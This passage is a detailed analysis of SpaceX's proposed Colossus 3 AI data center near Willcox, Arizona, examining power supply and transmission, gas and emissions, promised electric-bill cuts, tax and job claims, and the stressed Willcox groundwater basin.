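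The transmission lines are at least as uncertain as the power plants. In February Arizona Electric Power Cooperative (2026) told the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, which oversees grid reliability in the West, that its only project above 200 kilovolts to report was the solar and battery plant, which was already running. That plant connects to the grid at Cochise, a new 230-kilovolt substation near Apache's. The cooperative had studied how the plant's 261 MW would affect its own and neighboring systems and found no problems. Colossus 3 would draw 23 times as much power from the same part of the network. A 230-kilovolt line typically carries a few hundred megawatts, so bringing in 6 GW from elsewhere would take many such lines, or several at a higher voltage.

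Building the plants next door at Apache would avoid much of that, but someone would probably have to build gas pipelines instead of power lines. The campus could use 22 times as much electricity in a year as Apache generates. Even if the new gas plants burned half as much fuel per unit of electricity as Apache does, they would need about eleven times its current fuel supply.

Southline Transmission, which owns land beside the plant, could help with imports if it brought a high-voltage line to Apache. But in its application, SpaceX makes AEPCO responsible for supplying transmission. Southline's ownership of the land doesn't establish how much power a line could carry, when it would open or who would have the right to use it.

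Both cooperatives answered Mayes's questions about power in letters dated 30 November. The county posted the letters that evening, and Supervisor Gomez urged residents to read them, Tucson Daily Brief reported. The letters carry some weight because the cooperatives would have to do the work. But they are not supply contracts, and SpaceX's application, also dated 30 November, still refers to "ongoing contract negotiations." On 18 November, SSVEC's chief executive, Jason Bowling, said the cooperative had not endorsed the project. He wanted any protections in enforceable agreements, "not just bullets on a PowerPoint slide."

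County staff want the cooperatives to confirm, before each phase, how much power is available and where state approvals stand. This condition should keep SpaceX from overloading the local grid. But as Tucson Daily Brief describes it, only the hookup depends on the cooperatives' confirmation, so SpaceX could apparently put up a building before there was power to run it.

### What SpaceX has said about gas

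Accounts of SpaceX's plans for gas have differed. In November Occhino wrote that, according to the company, the Apache station would grow from about 1 GW to more than 6 GW. KJZZ then reported that Colossus 3 would rely on gas turbines until AEPCO could generate the 6 GW. On 3 December SpaceX told Tucson Daily Brief that there would be "no gas turbines and no on-site power plant."

The Apache statement and the December statement can both be true, because Apache belongs to AEPCO and lies outside the campus. AEPCO could add several gigawatts of gas there without SpaceX building a power plant. SpaceX was answering a question about the data center, so it most likely meant it would not put turbines on its own site. It could hardly have meant that no gas turbine anywhere would supply the campus, because the campus would draw on the grid, where gas is the largest source of electricity, and SpaceX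 would not decide which plants AEPCO runs.

If KJZZ meant turbines on the campus, SpaceX denied its report in December. The denial is better evidence because it came directly from the company, which had not confirmed KJZZ's report when Voltgrid News looked into it on 28 November. But the denial does not clearly rule out AEPCO or another company running temporary turbines next door. The standby generators would also burn natural gas, but SpaceX says it would run them only during outages and for testing.

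The Apache plant's 605 MW is well short of "about 1 gigawatt." The new solar and battery plant and a small older solar array bring the total to roughly 880 MW, so SpaceX probably counted those and rounded up. If it counted future capacity the same way, part of the "more than 6 gigawatts" would be solar panels and batteries, which can't run at full output all day.

Growing from 1 GW to 6 GW would add only about 5 GW, and AEPCO's present customers need much of the existing 1 GW. Unless "more than 6" means about 7, the campus would still need some power from elsewhere. The expansion would be equivalent to building eight more plants the size of Apache. For comparison, AEPCO sought state regulators' approval in 2022 to finance a few gas units.

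### What batteries and cutting back would do

The cooperatives would need far less new capacity if they could rely on the campus to use less power when the grid is under strain, because they would not have to build plants just to cover the worst few hours of the year.

The planned 24 GWh of batteries would hold about 25 times as much energy as the 940 MWh battery that the Arizona Daily Star described in AEPCO's plans for the Apache solar plant. They could power the whole campus for four hours, or half of it for eight, which would cover most of a summer evening.

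Batteries only store energy, so SpaceX would have to recharge them. If the grid connection can carry at most 6 GW and the campus draws nothing from it for four hours every evening, the campus can draw up to 120 GWh in the other 20 hours. Spread over the full day, that is an average of about 5 GW, or slightly less after battery losses. Emptying the batteries every day would therefore reduce the campus's computing by about a sixth. Doing so on only a few bad days a year would reduce its annual computing very little.

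If a shortage lasted for days, the batteries would run out and SpaceX would have to turn computers off, because all the standby generators together could supply only 1.5% of the full load. Whether SpaceX would do so willingly depends partly on its customers, since AI companies that rent its computers may want guaranteed access to them.

SpaceX should probably be willing to accept some power interruptions, because waiting for firm power would cost it far more revenue. Scientific American cites an estimate by Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, 6 GW would bring in $60 billion to $72 billion a year. Shutting down the whole campus for 100 hours would cost $700 million to $800 million, about 1% of a year's revenue, while waiting another year for firm power would cost the full $60 billion to $72 billion.

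Grid operators elsewhere have begun to offer this kind of bargain. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs much of the grid in the central United States, has a new service that connects big customers quickly but can cut off their power when the grid is strained (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*). In Texas, a final order for a data center beside a wind farm requires rapid cuts in power use during grid emergencies (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). There is no standard contract yet, and data center companies and utilities were still looking for common operating guidelines when Trabish (2026) wrote *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*.

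The electric service agreement for Colossus 3 would be the natural place to specify how far the campus must cut its demand, how quickly, and for how many hours a year. The agreement would also need either a penalty for failing to make the cuts or control equipment that lets the cooperatives make them directly. Without such terms, AEPCO would have to plan for the possibility that the campus will draw its full load on the summer evening when supply is tightest.

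A campus this large could also disrupt the grid by disconnecting suddenly. Data centers can switch to backup power almost instantly when the voltage dips. If 6 GW of demand, about 1.7 times Palo Verde's average output, disappeared at once, power plants would be producing far more than customers were using, and the resulting jump in frequency could knock other equipment offline. SSVEC members asked at their meeting whether big swings in SpaceX's demand could hurt service for their rural neighbors.

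Regulators are only now writing rules for computing loads. In November, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, and PJM, the largest American grid operator, sent separate proposals to federal regulators, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). Only NERC's standards could apply in Arizona.

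The same batteries could smooth out these swings if SpaceX set them up to do so. Neil Osnato, a consultant discussing the gas turbines and batteries planned for a SpaceX chip factory in Texas, said in Facilities Dive, "Gas provides energy and sustained capacity; batteries provide speed, stability, and continuity." Colossus 3 would have plenty of batteries on site but would depend on AEPCO for energy and sustained capacity.

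### The Memphis turbines

Mayes fears that SpaceX's buildings in Arizona will be ready before the power is, and that the company will then bring in refurbished jet engines, as she says it did at Colossus 1 in Memphis. (Many gas turbines for power generation are adapted from aircraft engines.)

The permit dispute has since spread to Mississippi, just across the state line. To power Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, the company installed more than 50 gas turbines there without federal air permits, according to Reuters reporting that KJZZ cited. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued. A few days after SpaceX's stock listing in June, the U.S. Justice Department moved to join the case on the company's side and asked the court to dismiss it. According to Scientific American, the department argued that turning off the turbines that power Colossus 2 would hold back American AI and harm national security.

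SpaceX would have the same incentive in Arizona to look for a faster source of power, whatever it intends now. Cleanview estimates that a finished 1.5 GW phase could earn $15 billion to $18 billion a year, and that each month it waited for power would cost more than $1 billion.

SpaceX's recent conduct in Texas is more reassuring about permits. The company obtained the state air permit for its Starbase turbines, and Walton (2026), in *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells*, reports that it has applied for another to run 4 GW of fuel cells in the state. Fuel cells make electricity from a fuel, usually natural gas, without burning it. In Arizona, a promise of "no gas turbines" would therefore still allow fuel cells, but a promise of "no on-site power plant" would rule them out.

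The Texas application suggests that SpaceX prefers to make its own power when it wants several gigawatts quickly. In Arizona it is relying on two cooperatives that have never served a load anywhere near this size. The fuel cells in Texas also make the $50 billion budget for Arizona look less strange. If the Texas campus runs on 4 GW or more, its $24 billion comes to at most about $6 billion per gigawatt, compared with $8.3 billion in Arizona. Counting only the turbines had implied $32 billion per gigawatt in Texas.

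### Likely fuel and emissions

Natural gas would probably supply most of the campus's electricity, at least at night. Gas already provides about 80% of Apache's output, and coal provides the rest. In late November, a utility chief executive said SpaceX won't commit in writing to renewable energy in the power deal (Davis, *Utility CEO*). The deal wouldn't require the cooperatives to buy solar power for the campus, but they could still buy a lot of it, because sunshine is plentiful and 24 GWh of batteries would make solar power more useful.

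Supplying all 53 TWh from gas would roughly double Arizona's gas-fired generation. Carbon dioxide emissions from the state's gas plants would also nearly double, or rise somewhat less if the new plants were more efficient than the old ones. Buying from the wider grid would not necessarily be much cleaner. Gas made up only 45% of Arizona's generation in 2025, but nuclear and solar plants already produce nearly all they can, so gas plants meet most extra demand until someone builds new supply.

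The Texas permit offers a rough guide to local air pollution. It allows 750 MW of turbines to emit up to 248 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. With the same limit per megawatt, 6 GW of gas plants would be allowed to emit about 2,000 tons a year. Who breathes that pollution depends on where the plants are. An expansion at Apache would put much of it near Willcox, and AEPCO would have to apply for the air permits.

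Coal is a smaller but less predictable part of this. AEPCO has planned to retire its last coal units by the end of 2027, with help from the federal grant. SpaceX wants to start building only months before then, and AEPCO could be tempted to keep the units open for a customer that needs every available megawatt. The federal government has also exempted Apache from tighter limits on toxic air pollution, which removes one reason to close the units on time.

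### What would settle the question

Tucson Electric Power gave better evidence of supply when it agreed to power another Arizona data center campus, in Pima County. The utility listed projects that would help it do so, with a size and a year for each, including a 400 MW battery due in 2025 and 2026, and solar farms of 160 MW in 2026 and 80 MW in 2027. All of these projects would also serve its other customers, and the data center's agreement covered only 286 MW, less than a twentieth of what SpaceX wants.

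A similar list for Colossus 3 would have to show which plants will serve each phase, who owns them, and when they will open. It would need signed contracts with the sellers for any power AEPCO plans to buy, and financing, air permits and equipment orders for any plants AEPCO plans to build. At this stage, a date for the first 1.5 GW would be more useful than any statement about 6 GW.

The cooperatives would also need to finish interconnection studies, which simulate what happens to the grid when a large new customer connects. The studies should test the hottest evenings, the failure of a major line, and the whole campus suddenly disconnecting. They would also show which lines and substations need upgrades. SpaceX has already offered $3.6 billion for such work, so a preliminary list of upgrades presumably exists.

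The state's review may not cover all of this. In August the Arizona Corporation Commission (2026) approved a faster process for agreements between cooperatives and very large customers. Its staff must check at least whether an agreement is in the public interest, whether the rates are reasonable, and whether other customers would subsidize the new one. None of these tests directly covers whether the power will be available on time, although staff could treat that as part of the public interest.

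A power contract could also be challenged in court after the commission approves it. The commission approved the Tucson agreement by a 4–1 vote in December 2025, and Mayes challenged the approval in court. She argued that the commission cannot let a utility and a data center operator "quietly agree to set their own rates," as quoted in The Center Square's *Mayes appeals after panel OKs energy deal with data center*. If she brought a similar case over Colossus 3, SpaceX could be building the first phase before a court decided whether its power contract was valid.

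## Whether local people would gain or lose money

Most households around Willcox would probably gain money while Colossus 3 was running and SpaceX was paying its bills, though much less than the largest advertised sums suggest. They could lose money if the cooperatives took on debt or long power contracts for the campus and SpaceX then left or shrank it. SpaceX's estimates of jobs and property tax look plausible, but its estimate of sales tax looks high.

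### What SpaceX says about electric bills

Tucson Daily Brief compared the several figures SpaceX has given for how far electric bills would fall. The last column below applies each figure to an example home that uses 800 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month and pays $120.

| Date | Where the figure appears | Reduction | Who would get it | Monthly saving on $120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | SpaceX's announcement | Up to 20% | Cooperative members | Up to $24 |
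| 25 November | SpaceX's post on X | Up to 40% | SSVEC residential customers | Up to $48 |
| 30 November | Application, summary | 10–40% | "Qualified" SSVEC residential accounts | $12–$48 |
| 30 November | Application, section on electric service | Roughly 20% | SSVEC residential customers | About $24 |
| Early December | SpaceX's project page | 10–40% | All SSVEC members, for the life of the project | $12–$48 |

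The application attributes the 20% figure to SSVEC. It is the most credible of the five because SSVEC would have to set the rates and operate under them. But Tucson Daily Brief reports that SSVEC wrote, in a letter included with the application, that the benefits "are not guaranteed." They depend on state approval and on a contract that is still being negotiated.

The promises also differ in who would benefit. "All members" would include shops and farms, which the application's wording leaves out, and SpaceX hasn't explained what makes a home "qualified." Some county residents would get nothing under any version, because SSVEC doesn't serve the whole county. Homes in Bisbee and Douglas, for example, get their power from Arizona Public Service.

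The range of 10% to 40% probably reflects the four construction phases, at about 10% each. SpaceX's figures for the SSVEC Foundation, the cooperative's charitable arm, follow the same pattern, ranging from $13 million to $53 million a year in the application's summary. A fee of one dollar per megawatt-hour, or a tenth of a cent per kWh, would raise about $13 million a year from a 1.5 GW phase and $53 million from the full 6 GW if the computers ran at full power all year. If the bill reductions work the same way, the example home would save about $12 a month at first and $48 only if SpaceX built everything.

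SSVEC has between 50,000 and 60,000 accounts, most of them homes. If 50,000 homes each paid $120 a month, their bills would total $72 million a year. A 10% cut would cost $7.2 million a year, a 20% cut $14.4 million and a 40% cut $28.8 million. SpaceX could easily afford any of these. The finished campus would bring in enough to cover a year of the 20% cut in a little over two hours, based on Cleanview's estimate of what AI data centers earn.

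The cuts would cost little because so few homes would share them. By contrast, Alabama Power's proposed rate cut of about $160 million next year would save the average household only $4 a month, according to *Alabama power customers may get a rate cut* (Duggins, 2026).

### The $260 million and the $200 million

SpaceX's project page also lists $260 million a year for SSVEC members, "on top of residential bill reduction." Divided among 50,000 homes, that would be $5,200 each, more than three times the example home's annual electricity bill. Households are unlikely to receive checks for that amount.

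SpaceX told Tucson Daily Brief in an email on 3 December that the $260 million covers "residential bill relief, the SSVEC Foundation, and new capital credits." That total includes the bill reduction, which the project page lists as additional to the $260 million. The email is probably more reliable because it came later and gives a breakdown, so adding the two benefits together likely counts the bill reduction twice.

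Even after a 40% bill cut ($29 million) and the largest payment to the foundation ($53 million), nearly $180 million would remain for capital credits, which are members' shares of the money a cooperative has left after paying its costs. Cooperatives usually keep this money for years, often decades, to pay for equipment before returning it to members. A capital credit is therefore worth much less to a household than the same amount off this month's bill.

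If SpaceX were an ordinary member, almost all the credits from its purchases would go to SpaceX, because cooperatives normally divide the surplus according to how much each member has spent on power. At full load the campus would use about 110 times as much electricity as 50,000 homes using 800 kWh a month each.

SSVEC could try to avoid this by serving the company as a nonmember, but electric cooperatives generally keep their federal tax exemption only if members supply at least 85% of their income. De Leon reported that Bowling, SSVEC's chief executive, said SpaceX will not be a member "until they apply for membership." The power contract could also give SpaceX a smaller share of the credits, or none. Until it does, households have less reason to count on the largest part of the $260 million than on the rest.

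The other $200 million a year is for AEPCO members statewide. These are mostly local cooperatives, so households would see the money only if their cooperatives passed it on through lower rates or credits. Divided among the roughly 400,000 people AEPCO serves, it would be $500 per person a year. SSVEC buys wholesale power from AEPCO, so some of the $200 million might reach the same households as the $260 million, or might already be included in it.

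Together the two sums come to $460 million a year, or about nine-tenths of a cent for each kWh the finished campus would use. SpaceX could afford that. But both sums appear to be based on the full 6 GW, and the first phase would produce only about a quarter as much.

### How one customer can lower or raise everyone's rates

Many of a cooperative's costs, such as maintaining poles, staffing an office and repaying loans on old plants, barely change with how much power it sells. If these fixed costs come to $60 million a year and members buy a billion kWh, each kWh has to cover six cents of them. If a new customer pays $15 million toward the same costs without adding to them, the other members' share falls to 4.5 cents per kWh.

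This is the usual economic case for data centers, and it is sound but incomplete. *Leveraging Large Loads to Improve the US Electricity System* (2026), a presentation by the consultancy Bates White, argues that large customers help pay off old costs, which can include storm damage and power plants that closed before customers had finished paying for them. AEPCO may retire its coal units before its customers have finished paying for them.

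The campus would use so much power that a contribution of only a tenth of a cent per kWh would raise $53 million a year at full consumption, nearly three-quarters of what the 50,000 example homes pay for power. But if SpaceX's price were a tenth of a cent per kWh too low to cover the cost of serving the campus, the cooperatives would be $53 million short every year. That is about $1,050 for each of those homes, which could double some people's bills.

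SSVEC's members could pay for part of any new power plants, even if SSVEC charged SpaceX a fair retail price. New plants often cost more than plants that customers have been paying off for decades, and members would share that cost if AEPCO put it into a single wholesale rate. They would need protection in both SpaceX's retail tariff and AEPCO's wholesale rate. Berkeley Lab (2026), a national laboratory in California, covers large customers' tariffs and wholesale rates separately in a report on connecting those customers to the grid.

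Buying power for the campus instead of building plants could raise market prices, and with them the cost of the power AEPCO already buys for its present customers. SpaceX wrote in its November letter that it and AEPCO would buy wholesale power from across the Western grid, and that the Apache plant is not directly contracted to serve the campus. If half of a home's 800 kWh a month came from the market and the price rose by one cent per kWh, the home would pay $4 more a month, a third of what a 10% cut would save it. It would be much harder to write a contract that makes SpaceX cover this increase than one that makes it pay for the power it uses.

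Studies from elsewhere support both the hopes and the fears. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle compared retail electricity prices across American states from 2019 to 2024. Prices tended to rise less, or even fall after adjusting for inflation, in states where demand for electricity grew faster. One would expect this if more customers were sharing the same fixed costs.

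The same year, however, the independent market monitor for the grid operator PJM concluded that data centers accounted for about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of PJM's 2025–26 capacity auction. The auction pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. The monitor calculated the data centers' share by rerunning the auction without their existing and expected demand.

These results are compatible. The comparison of states covers years when many utilities had capacity to spare, and it includes every kind of new demand. The auction shows what happens when supply is short and everyone pays the price needed to attract the last few plants. Arizona has no such auction, so the costs of a shortage would come from buying power and building plants instead. The cooperatives do not have enough power for even the first phase, so their situation looks more like PJM's than like that of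 a utility with idle plants. Local bills could still fall, but only if SpaceX paid more than all the new costs it caused.

### What the $3.6 billion would pay for

SpaceX has offered to pay for $3.6 billion in grid upgrades, which the cooperatives would own. About $0.5 billion would come in the first phase. The money would go to power lines and substations, according to a county outline of the proposed development agreement reported by Tucson Daily Brief.

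The size of the grid pledge fits that description. Spread over 6 GW, it comes to $600 per kilowatt. West Virginia regulators have just approved a $2.5 billion gas plant planned at about 1,200 MW, or roughly $2,100 per kilowatt (Utility Dive, *West Virginia greenlights $2.5B gas plant*, 2026). At that price, 6 GW of gas plants would cost about $12.5 billion, or nearly $15 billion with a normal reserve. The pledge would cover less than a third of the $12.5 billion, with nothing left for power lines.

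SpaceX would pay for the power plants through the price of its electricity, as most customers do. This need not cost anyone else money, but it is much riskier for the cooperatives' members than the grid upgrades, which SpaceX says it would prepay so that the cooperatives would not have to borrow for them. A plant or a long-term power contract is paid off over decades, and someone else would have to keep paying if SpaceX stopped.

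The first phase looks cheap to connect, at about $330 per kilowatt, while the remaining $3.1 billion works out at nearly $700 per kilowatt for the other three phases. The difference would make sense if the first phase could use spare capacity on the existing network and the later ones needed long new lines. Six-sevenths of the advertised grid investment would come only if SpaceX went beyond the first phase.

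The $3.6 billion is an estimate, and large power lines often go over budget. In its letter, SpaceX promises to prepay "the grid upgrades needed to serve the campus," which seems to mean the full cost, even if it exceeds the estimate. The final contract would need to make this explicit, because a 20% overrun would add $720 million.

The campus may also create costs on other companies' lines. *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) reports an expert's view that local grid projects are fairly easy to trace to a particular data center, while regional upgrades raise harder questions about who benefits and who should pay. SpaceX should clearly pay for a new substation beside the campus. But a stronger line two counties away might serve the campus, a growing suburb and a solar farm, and its owner might charge everyone who uses it. If the campus does buy power from across the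 West, some of the upgrades it needs could be regional.

### If SpaceX left early

At the cooperative's November meeting, members asked who would pay if SSVEC borrowed for lines or substations and SpaceX then delayed the project, shrank it or withdrew. One said that without firm answers, members "are signing a blank check," according to De Leon. Members wanted a written guarantee that rates for homes and small businesses would never increase to cover the project.

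Prepayment would remove much of this worry because it would leave no loan to repay on the lines. But the cooperatives would still own $3.6 billion of equipment, which they would have to maintain, insure or remove. If that cost just 1% of the equipment's value, they would pay $36 million a year, more than the 50,000 example homes would save from a 40% rate cut. They could save money by shutting down some lines, but removing those lines would also cost money.

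A cooperative in Kentucky has been through a smaller version of this. Big Rivers Electric Corporation (2026) told state regulators in a contract filing that an aluminum smelter in Hawesville had been closed since 2022. The area lost more than 600 jobs because of the closure, and the cooperative lost significant transmission revenue. Big Rivers has kept maintaining 482 MW of transmission capacity for the site. A new owner, TeraWulf, now plans to use that capacity under a contract that passes market power costs through to the company. The lines therefore kept some value, but the cooperative waited about four years for a new customer.

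If SpaceX left, Colossus 3 might be easier to fill than a closed smelter. Data center developers are looking nearly everywhere for sites with power, and the Edison Electric Institute's *Large Load Projects and Tariffs* (2026) counts more than 71 GW of announced projects for large customers among the institute's member utilities alone. But SpaceX would be most likely to leave if demand for AI computing collapsed. Other developers would then be abandoning sites too, so the cooperatives can't count on finding a replacement.

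Power plants would be the bigger problem. If AEPCO borrowed to build 1.5 GW of gas plants for the first phase at West Virginia's price, it would owe about $3.1 billion, or nearly $8,000 for each person it serves. It could reduce the loss by selling the plants or their power, and might even recover everything if the region were short of electricity, which it might not be after an AI slump.

According to SpaceX's stock-listing documents, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for computing at the first two Colossus sites. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. The contract doesn't cover Arizona, and most of SpaceX's customers might stay for years. Still, if SpaceX rented out Colossus 3 on similar terms, it could lose a major tenant in three months while the cooperatives had obligations lasting thirty years.

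Other states have started to address this mismatch in advance. EPRI, the utilities' research institute, describes measures in Virginia, Illinois, New York, Pennsylvania and Colorado that would make large customers pay for infrastructure through deposits, surcharges or minimum bills. With a minimum bill, a customer that has reserved 1,500 MW pays for most of it even if it uses only 500 MW. SpaceX says it would post financial security before receiving power. Security equal to a few months of electricity bills would protect the cooperatives if SpaceX paid late, but to protect them if SpaceX left, it would have to cover the unpaid cost of any power plants and contracts.

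The Tucson Electric Power contract that Arizona regulators approved last year is only partly reassuring for Cochise County. If the Pima County data center closed, growth in Tucson could eventually use its power, because the center is a modest addition to a utility serving a large city. AEPCO's customers could hardly grow enough to use 6 GW. To be useful, the state's check for cross-subsidies should therefore cover the years after the campus might close, as well as the years when SpaceX is paying.

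### Property taxes

SpaceX's Riley Trettel told the 4 November community meeting that the project would generate $30 million to $100 million in new property tax. He also said it would lower residents' property taxes by 20%, according to Occhino. The revenue figures are presumably annual, and the lower one may again be for the first phase and the higher one for the full campus.

These numbers are small beside a $50 billion investment, but Arizona's tax rules explain why. The state taxes commercial property on only a fraction of its value, due to be 15% in 2027. It also values most business equipment bought since 2022 at just 2.5% of its cost. The difference between buildings and computers is therefore enormous:

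- A billion dollars' worth of buildings has a taxable value of $150 million. At a combined local rate of 10%, which is an illustration, the owner would pay $15 million a year.
- A billion dollars' worth of computers counts as $25 million, of which $3.75 million is taxable. At the same rate, the owner would pay $375,000.

At these rates, raising $30 million a year would require about $2 billion of buildings and other fully taxed property, and raising $100 million would require about $6.7 billion. With nine huge buildings on the site, even $100 million is possible. Whether the $50 billion includes the chips would make little difference, since Arizona hardly taxes them. Cooling systems, electrical gear and 24 GWh of batteries could bring in forty times as much tax if the county assessor counts them as part of the buildings rather than as equipment.

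SpaceX can't cut property taxes itself, because the county, the school districts and other local bodies set their own rates. If they kept collecting the same total from a larger tax base, each existing owner would pay less. For everyone's tax to fall by 20%, the base would have to grow by 25% and the total collected would have to stay the same. A homeowner who now pays $1,500 a year would then save $300.

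The saving would also depend on where people live. Homeowners in the campus's school district would share in a much larger school tax base, while those in Sierra Vista would benefit only from countywide taxes unless their own school district also gained. Arizona gives less state aid to school districts with more taxable property, so some of the gain could go to the state budget. A 20% cut is conceivable for some owners near the site but doubtful for the whole county.

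The City of Willcox would get no property tax from the campus, because the site is outside its limits, but it could collect more sales tax when workers shop, eat and stay there. In Texas, SpaceX asked the city of Brownsville to give up the land for the company's other new campus, then offered the city $220 million for water and wastewater projects, Occhino reports. That offer may be a more useful guide for Willcox's request for a benefits agreement than any tax forecast.

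In Texas, Cameron County commissioners voted 3–2 in November against pursuing talks on a ten-year exemption from all county property tax for SpaceX's planned campus there. The city of Starbase is due to consider its own tax break for the project on 9 December, the day of the Arizona hearing. An exemption in Cochise County like the one proposed in Cameron County would remove most of the benefit Trettel described, so it matters whether his $30 million to $100 million assumes that SpaceX will pay the normal rate throughout.

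Memphis collected all the taxes that xAI owed by the deadline and created a $3.2 million fund for communities affected by the company's operations, according to Teslarati's *Memphis to use xAI taxes for neighborhood improvements*. A city ordinance reserves a quarter of xAI's property tax for such neighborhoods, so the city's total from that tax would be about $12.8 million. The ordinance shows that a local government can reserve part of the money for the people living closest, but Memphis has different tax rules and a much smaller data center, so its total is a poor guide to how much Cochise County would get.

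### The $250 million in sales tax

SpaceX's application projects a one-time sales tax benefit of $250 million. Cochise County's general sales tax is half a percent, and half a percent of $50 billion is exactly $250 million. This suggests that the projection applies the county's rate to the full cost of the campus, though the match could be a coincidence.

If SpaceX did calculate the figure that way, it is almost certainly too high, because much of a $50 billion project would not be taxable. Buyers don't pay sales tax on land, and Arizona generally taxes only 65% of the price of a construction contract. Since 2013, the state has also exempted qualifying data centers' equipment from state and local sales tax. In January 2026, Governor Katie Hobbs called for an end to that exemption. If it covered even half of the $50 billion, the county's share would fall below $125 million.

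The $250 million figure is more plausible if it includes the state's share of the tax. Arizona's rate is 5.6% and the county's is 0.5%, so together they would raise that amount on only about $4.1 billion of taxable purchases. But more than nine-tenths of the money would go to the state first, and local people would benefit only from what the state shares with local governments or spends in the county. Residents can't judge the promise without knowing which government would receive the money and whether SpaceX plans to claim the exemption.

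The $250 million, whoever receives it, would come while SpaceX was building and buying equipment. It could pay for a road or a fire station, but not for deputies or firefighters year after year. Sales tax on the campus's electricity might last longer. If the campus paid $50 per megawatt-hour, its power would cost about $2.6 billion a year at full load, and the county's half-percent tax would raise around $13 million a year, provided no exemption applied.

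### Jobs

*SpaceX's $50B Cochise County data center plan pits jobs against groundwater* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026) gives a total of 6,500 jobs, which matches SpaceX's 1,000 permanent jobs plus the 5,500 construction workers it expects at the peak. That sum isn't very meaningful, because construction will be nearly over by the time all the permanent jobs exist.

The 1,000 jobs include contractors working on the site, such as guards, cleaners and electricians, who may be paid less than SpaceX's own employees. If the jobs arrive evenly with the four phases, the first would bring about 250. SpaceX's post on X calls the jobs "local," which describes where the work would be and doesn't mean that current residents would be hired.

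An estimate of 1,000 permanent jobs is reasonable for a data center this large. When Meta announced a giant data center in Louisiana in 2024, the state expected at least 500 permanent jobs and 5,000 construction workers at the peak. Meta planned about 2 GW there, so SpaceX is promising fewer permanent jobs per gigawatt. Both figures are forecasts, and the number of people who will work at these sites in ten years is uncertain. AI may reduce it, since companies already use AI to monitor equipment and diagnose faults.

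The campus would employ very few people for the electricity it uses compared with older industries. The Kentucky smelter employed more than 600 people at a site with 482 MW of transmission capacity, or about seven times as many jobs per megawatt as SpaceX expects at the campus. If electricity in southeastern Arizona is scarce, giving 6 GW to one data center could mean turning away employers who would hire more people with the same power. The comparison matters much less if the cooperatives can add enough power for everyone.

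1,000 jobs would be a lot for the area around Willcox. If each paid an assumed $60,000 a year, the total would be $60 million, about four times the annual savings from a 20% cut in SSVEC's home electric bills. A job would be worth far more to the person who got it than any rate cut. The number of jobs that went to current county residents would depend on training, hiring, and whether SpaceX brought experienced crews from Memphis or Texas.

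The construction jobs would be a larger but shorter boost. At the peak, builders would outnumber permanent staff by more than five to one, and many would probably come from Tucson or farther away because the county has so few people. Motels, restaurants and equipment suppliers would do well for several years, then lose most of those customers.

Changes in the housing market would help some local people and hurt others. Occhino recounts that a teacher in Brownsville told The Texas Tribune her home had tripled in value since SpaceX arrived. Owners near Willcox who wanted to sell might see a similar gain, unless noise or worries about water put buyers off. Renters wouldn't share in that gain, and a few thousand workers looking for rooms could easily raise their rent by more than the $24 a month they would save from a 20% cut in their electric bill.

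## What the campus would mean for groundwater

The campus itself would use very little water, about as much in a year as five acres of local farmland. The power plants that supply it could use thousands of times more, or only a modest amount, depending mostly on how their owners cool them. SpaceX's water promises cover the campus, but the larger risk to the aquifer comes from plants that AEPCO or other companies might build nearby.

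### How fast the basin is losing water

The Willcox basin covers about 1,900 square miles and has no reliable river or canal, so nearly everyone there depends on wells. The state regulates groundwater there as part of an active management area (AMA). According to the Arizona Department of Water Resources' *Willcox AMA Management Plan Development* (2025), the aquifer gains an average of about 52,000 acre-feet a year and loses 206,000, mostly through wells, for a net loss of 154,000. These are five-year averages.

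These are rough estimates. A year earlier, the Arizona Department of Water Resources' *Director's Order Initiating Proceedings and Order for Hearing* (2024) put inflow at 70,000 acre-feet and outflow at 247,000, a loss of 177,000. The two estimates of the loss differ by more than 2,000 times what SpaceX says its finished campus would use in a year. Farms account for most of the pumping. In 2022 they used 155,805 acre-feet, while industry used 11,268 and towns used 910.

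Pumping has far exceeded recharge since the 1940s. By 2015 the basin had lost about 5.7 million acre-feet, and the water table had fallen by as much as 400 feet in places, according to the Arizona Department of Water Resources (2024). The loss since 1940 averages 76,000 acre-feet a year, about half the current rate. The department's *Willcox AMA Management Goal & Management Plan* (2025) counts 71 monitored wells that have gone dry, 29 of them in the last ten years.

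The ground is sinking too. As wells drain the spaces between grains of sediment, the sediment packs down, and the aquifer permanently loses some of its capacity to hold water. Parts of the basin have sunk by as much as 11.5 feet. The fastest rate the state measured rose from 1.2 inches a year in 1996 to 2.8 inches in 2023, and it has since reached 6.3 inches.

The ground cracks where it sinks unevenly over buried ridges of rock, and running water widens the cracks into fissures. Geologists have mapped about 55 miles of fissures in the basin. They have affected roads, a gas pipeline and a power plant. The plant is probably Apache, based on state maps that a resident described to the supervisors.

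This is a risk for SpaceX even if the campus uses no groundwater. Each computing building would have a floor of more than 11 acres and pipes full of coolant, in an area where other people's wells are making the ground sink. Roofs that large also shed a lot of rain, which could open a hidden crack if the drainage sent water into it. The department considers it very difficult to predict where fissures will form, so SpaceX would need a careful ground survey before deciding where to put the buildings.

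### What the state controls

Arizona began regulating the basin's groundwater in January 2025, although local voters had rejected regulation in 2022. Farmers may now irrigate only land they irrigated in the five years before October 2024. Owners of larger wells had until 8 April 2026 to claim a right based on past use, and the Arizona Department of Water Resources warned that anyone who missed the deadline would lose that right.

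Wells that pump no more than 35 gallons a minute are mostly exempt. For commercial use, such a well may supply no more than 10 acre-feet a year, according to the Arizona Department of Water Resources' *FAQs for Willcox AMA* (2022). That is the upper end of SpaceX's estimate of the finished campus's water use, so one small well could probably supply the campus under state law.

The conditions that county staff propose are stricter. Tucson Daily Brief reports that they would ban new wells for the project anywhere in the basin and prohibit using groundwater for cooling, but still allow it for drinking water and restrooms. The county's zoning rules don't restrict how much water a project can use, so without such conditions the county would have no limit to apply. The reported well ban covers only new wells, so SpaceX could perhaps use an existing one. Some of the 19 neighboring parcels it owns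 or has under contract may have wells.

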